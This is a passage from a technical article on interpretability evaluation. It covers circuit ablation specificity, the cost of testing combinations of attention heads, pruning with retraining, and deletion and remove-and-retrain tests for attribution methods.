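A circuit can do more damage than a random group when ablated and still not be specific to the behaviour. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tested for specificity by ablating the circuits for six tasks and measuring accuracy on every task. When the units were heads and MLP layers, most circuits did more damage than the random control, but ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. With individual neurons as the units, the difference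 was 29.4 points.

The neuron circuits also varied widely between examples. For a typical task, neurons that appeared in at least half of the examples made up only 3.9 percent of the circuit for a single example, compared with 88.6 percent for heads and MLP layers. A list of neurons for the whole task may therefore not help much in explaining any one prediction.

The attribution method can also influence which components a circuit contains more than the task does. The paper compared relevance patching with a version of attribution patching that averages gradients along a path between two prompts. For the same task, the two methods' circuits of heads and MLP layers shared 23 percent of the components in either circuit. The path-averaging method's circuits for two different tasks shared 56 percent.

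Random groups are easy to outperform, so researchers can also test a selection against one made by another sensible method. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) compared image-generator features chosen from an attribution graph with the same number chosen because they were active together. Annotators judged the images without knowing which method had produced them, and the features from the graph destroyed the object in the picture less often.

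### The cost of testing combinations

BERT, a language model from 2018, has 144 attention heads in its smaller version. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) notes that ablating each head alone takes 144 evaluations. The number rises quickly for combinations. The table assumes 100 prompts and a computer that completes 100 runs per second:

| Heads ablated together | Combinations | Time |
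|---|---|---|
| 1 | 144 | 2.4 minutes |
| 2 | 10,296 | 2.9 hours |
| 3 | 487,344 | 5.6 days |
| 4 | 17,178,876 | 199 days |

Testing all pairs would find A and B, but would miss some other kinds of redundancy. In the majority vote with nine components, ablating any four or fewer components doesn't change the output.

Mueller suggests greedy search as a compromise. One version repeatedly removes the head whose removal hurts performance least. Ranking all 144 heads this way takes at most 10,440 ablations per prompt, about as many as testing every pair, but it can find sufficient sets of any size. In the invented example, it would remove C, then B, and then keep A, because removing A would cause a large drop in performance. The result is evidence that A can maintain performance without B, but it would be wrong to conclude that B doesn't matter.

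Conditional ablation needs far fewer runs when a researcher already has a candidate head. After removing A, ablating each of the other 143 heads would reveal B. But A is hard to identify as a candidate because removing it alone has an effect of only 0.1. Repeating the search from every head would amount to testing every pair.

Learned masks adjust all the components together by gradient descent, so the compute they need depends mainly on the number of training steps. They can find sets of components that no ranking by individual effect would identify, but they aren't guaranteed to find the smallest set, and they can assemble circuits that the model doesn't use. Adversarial masks instead search for a combination of components for which the proposed explanation fails.

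Another approach ablates random combinations of components and estimates many individual effects from a small number of tests. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) ranked 1,152 heads using 200 tests. Each test ablated about 5 percent of the heads, and a linear model estimated each head's effect from the results. The paper treats this as a way to rank heads and doesn't assume that they act independently. The method could not reliably detect redundant pairs, because any given pair would be ablated together in only 0.5 tests on average.

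Senthil Kumar makes exhaustive testing possible by changing the model. The method repeatedly removes the connections with the lowest attribution scores and trains a small add-on to restore the original outputs. Across four tasks and eight models, the final circuits had between 3 and 1,976 connections. The results show how much single ablations can miss:

- In a typical circuit, only 2.5 to 15 percent of the connections, depending on the task, lowered accuracy by at least 0.05 when removed alone.
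- In 48 circuits where Senthil Kumar tested every pair, at least one pair had a joint effect that differed from the sum of its separate effects.
- Of 19 circuits small enough to test every subset, 11 contained no smaller subset that worked. In the worst case, the search had kept 12 connections when 3 were enough.

The subset tests replaced everything outside the subset at once, so they show only the weaker kind of sufficiency. The circuits also describe the retrained model rather than the original. The two models gave the same answer on a median of 96.5 percent of test examples.

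Attribution scores from the intact model were a poor guide to which connections would matter once most of the others were gone. The full method, which recalculated the scores after each cut, had a median accuracy of 0.965 for circuits with 16 or fewer connections. Ranking the connections once and making a single cut to the same size gave 0.026, even with additional training afterwards.

### Deletion and retraining tests

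Researchers also use removal to judge whole explanations. A deletion test removes the input features with the highest scores, runs the same model, and measures how far its confidence falls. A large fall is evidence that the model's output depends on those features as a group. But an image with most of its pixels blacked out is unlike the training data, so the unusual input may cause part of the fall.

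Remove and retrain (ROAR) tries to avoid this problem. It removes the highest-scoring features from every image in the dataset and trains a new model on what remains. If the new model performs badly, the explanation counts as good. In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026) confirmed an earlier finding that popular attribution methods do worse than random scores on this test. They argue that this result is mainly due to flaws in the test.

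One reason is that, as with leave-one-covariate-out, a new model trained without a feature can use a copy of it instead. An explanation would therefore fail ROAR even if it correctly credited the one copy that the original model used.

The other reason is that a useful pixel can receive a negative score. A pixel that belongs to a kite might add 1 to the logit for "kite" and 3 to the logit for "parachute", which lowers the probability of "kite". ROAR removes the pixels with the highest positive scores first, so it leaves this pixel in place, and the new model can learn to recognise kites from it. Removing features in order of absolute score fixes this problem but not redundancy.

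Cai and colleagues prefer to keep the highest-scoring features and remove the rest. They also propose a cheaper version that retrains only the model's final layer, using a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training time. Each test answers a different question:

| Test | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Remove the top features, same model | Does this model's output depend on them as a group? |
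| Remove the top features, retrain fully | Can a new model predict the label from what remains? |
| Keep the top features, retrain fully | Can a new model predict the label from these features? |
| Keep the top features, retrain the final layer | Do these features preserve enough of the model's internal signals to predict the label? |

Only the deletion test leaves the model unchanged, so it gives the most direct evidence of what that model depends on. Full retraining is more useful for finding out what information the data contain. Retraining only the final layer is a compromise, because the earlier layers still process the image as before.

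On three small image datasets, integrated gradients consistently ranked above plain gradients and smoothed gradients in the tests that kept the top features. Cai and colleagues take this as support for the new tests, because integrated gradients has the stronger theoretical basis. This argument is partly circular, since the tests are meant to show which method works best. The tests also replace removed pixels with the same baseline that integrated gradients uses, which may favour that method.

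The ranking did not hold for every model. On photographs, integrated gradients did well with ResNet50, a convolutional network, but barely better than random with SwinT, a transformer. Cai and colleagues suggest saturation or cancellation as the cause, and illustrate cancellation with the function (x₁ − x₂)² at x₁ = x₂ = 1. With a baseline of 0, the two inputs stay equal along the path, so integrated gradients gives both a score of 0. A deletion test that removed both inputs together would seem to confirm those scores, because the output would stay at 0, even though removing either input alone would change it to 1.
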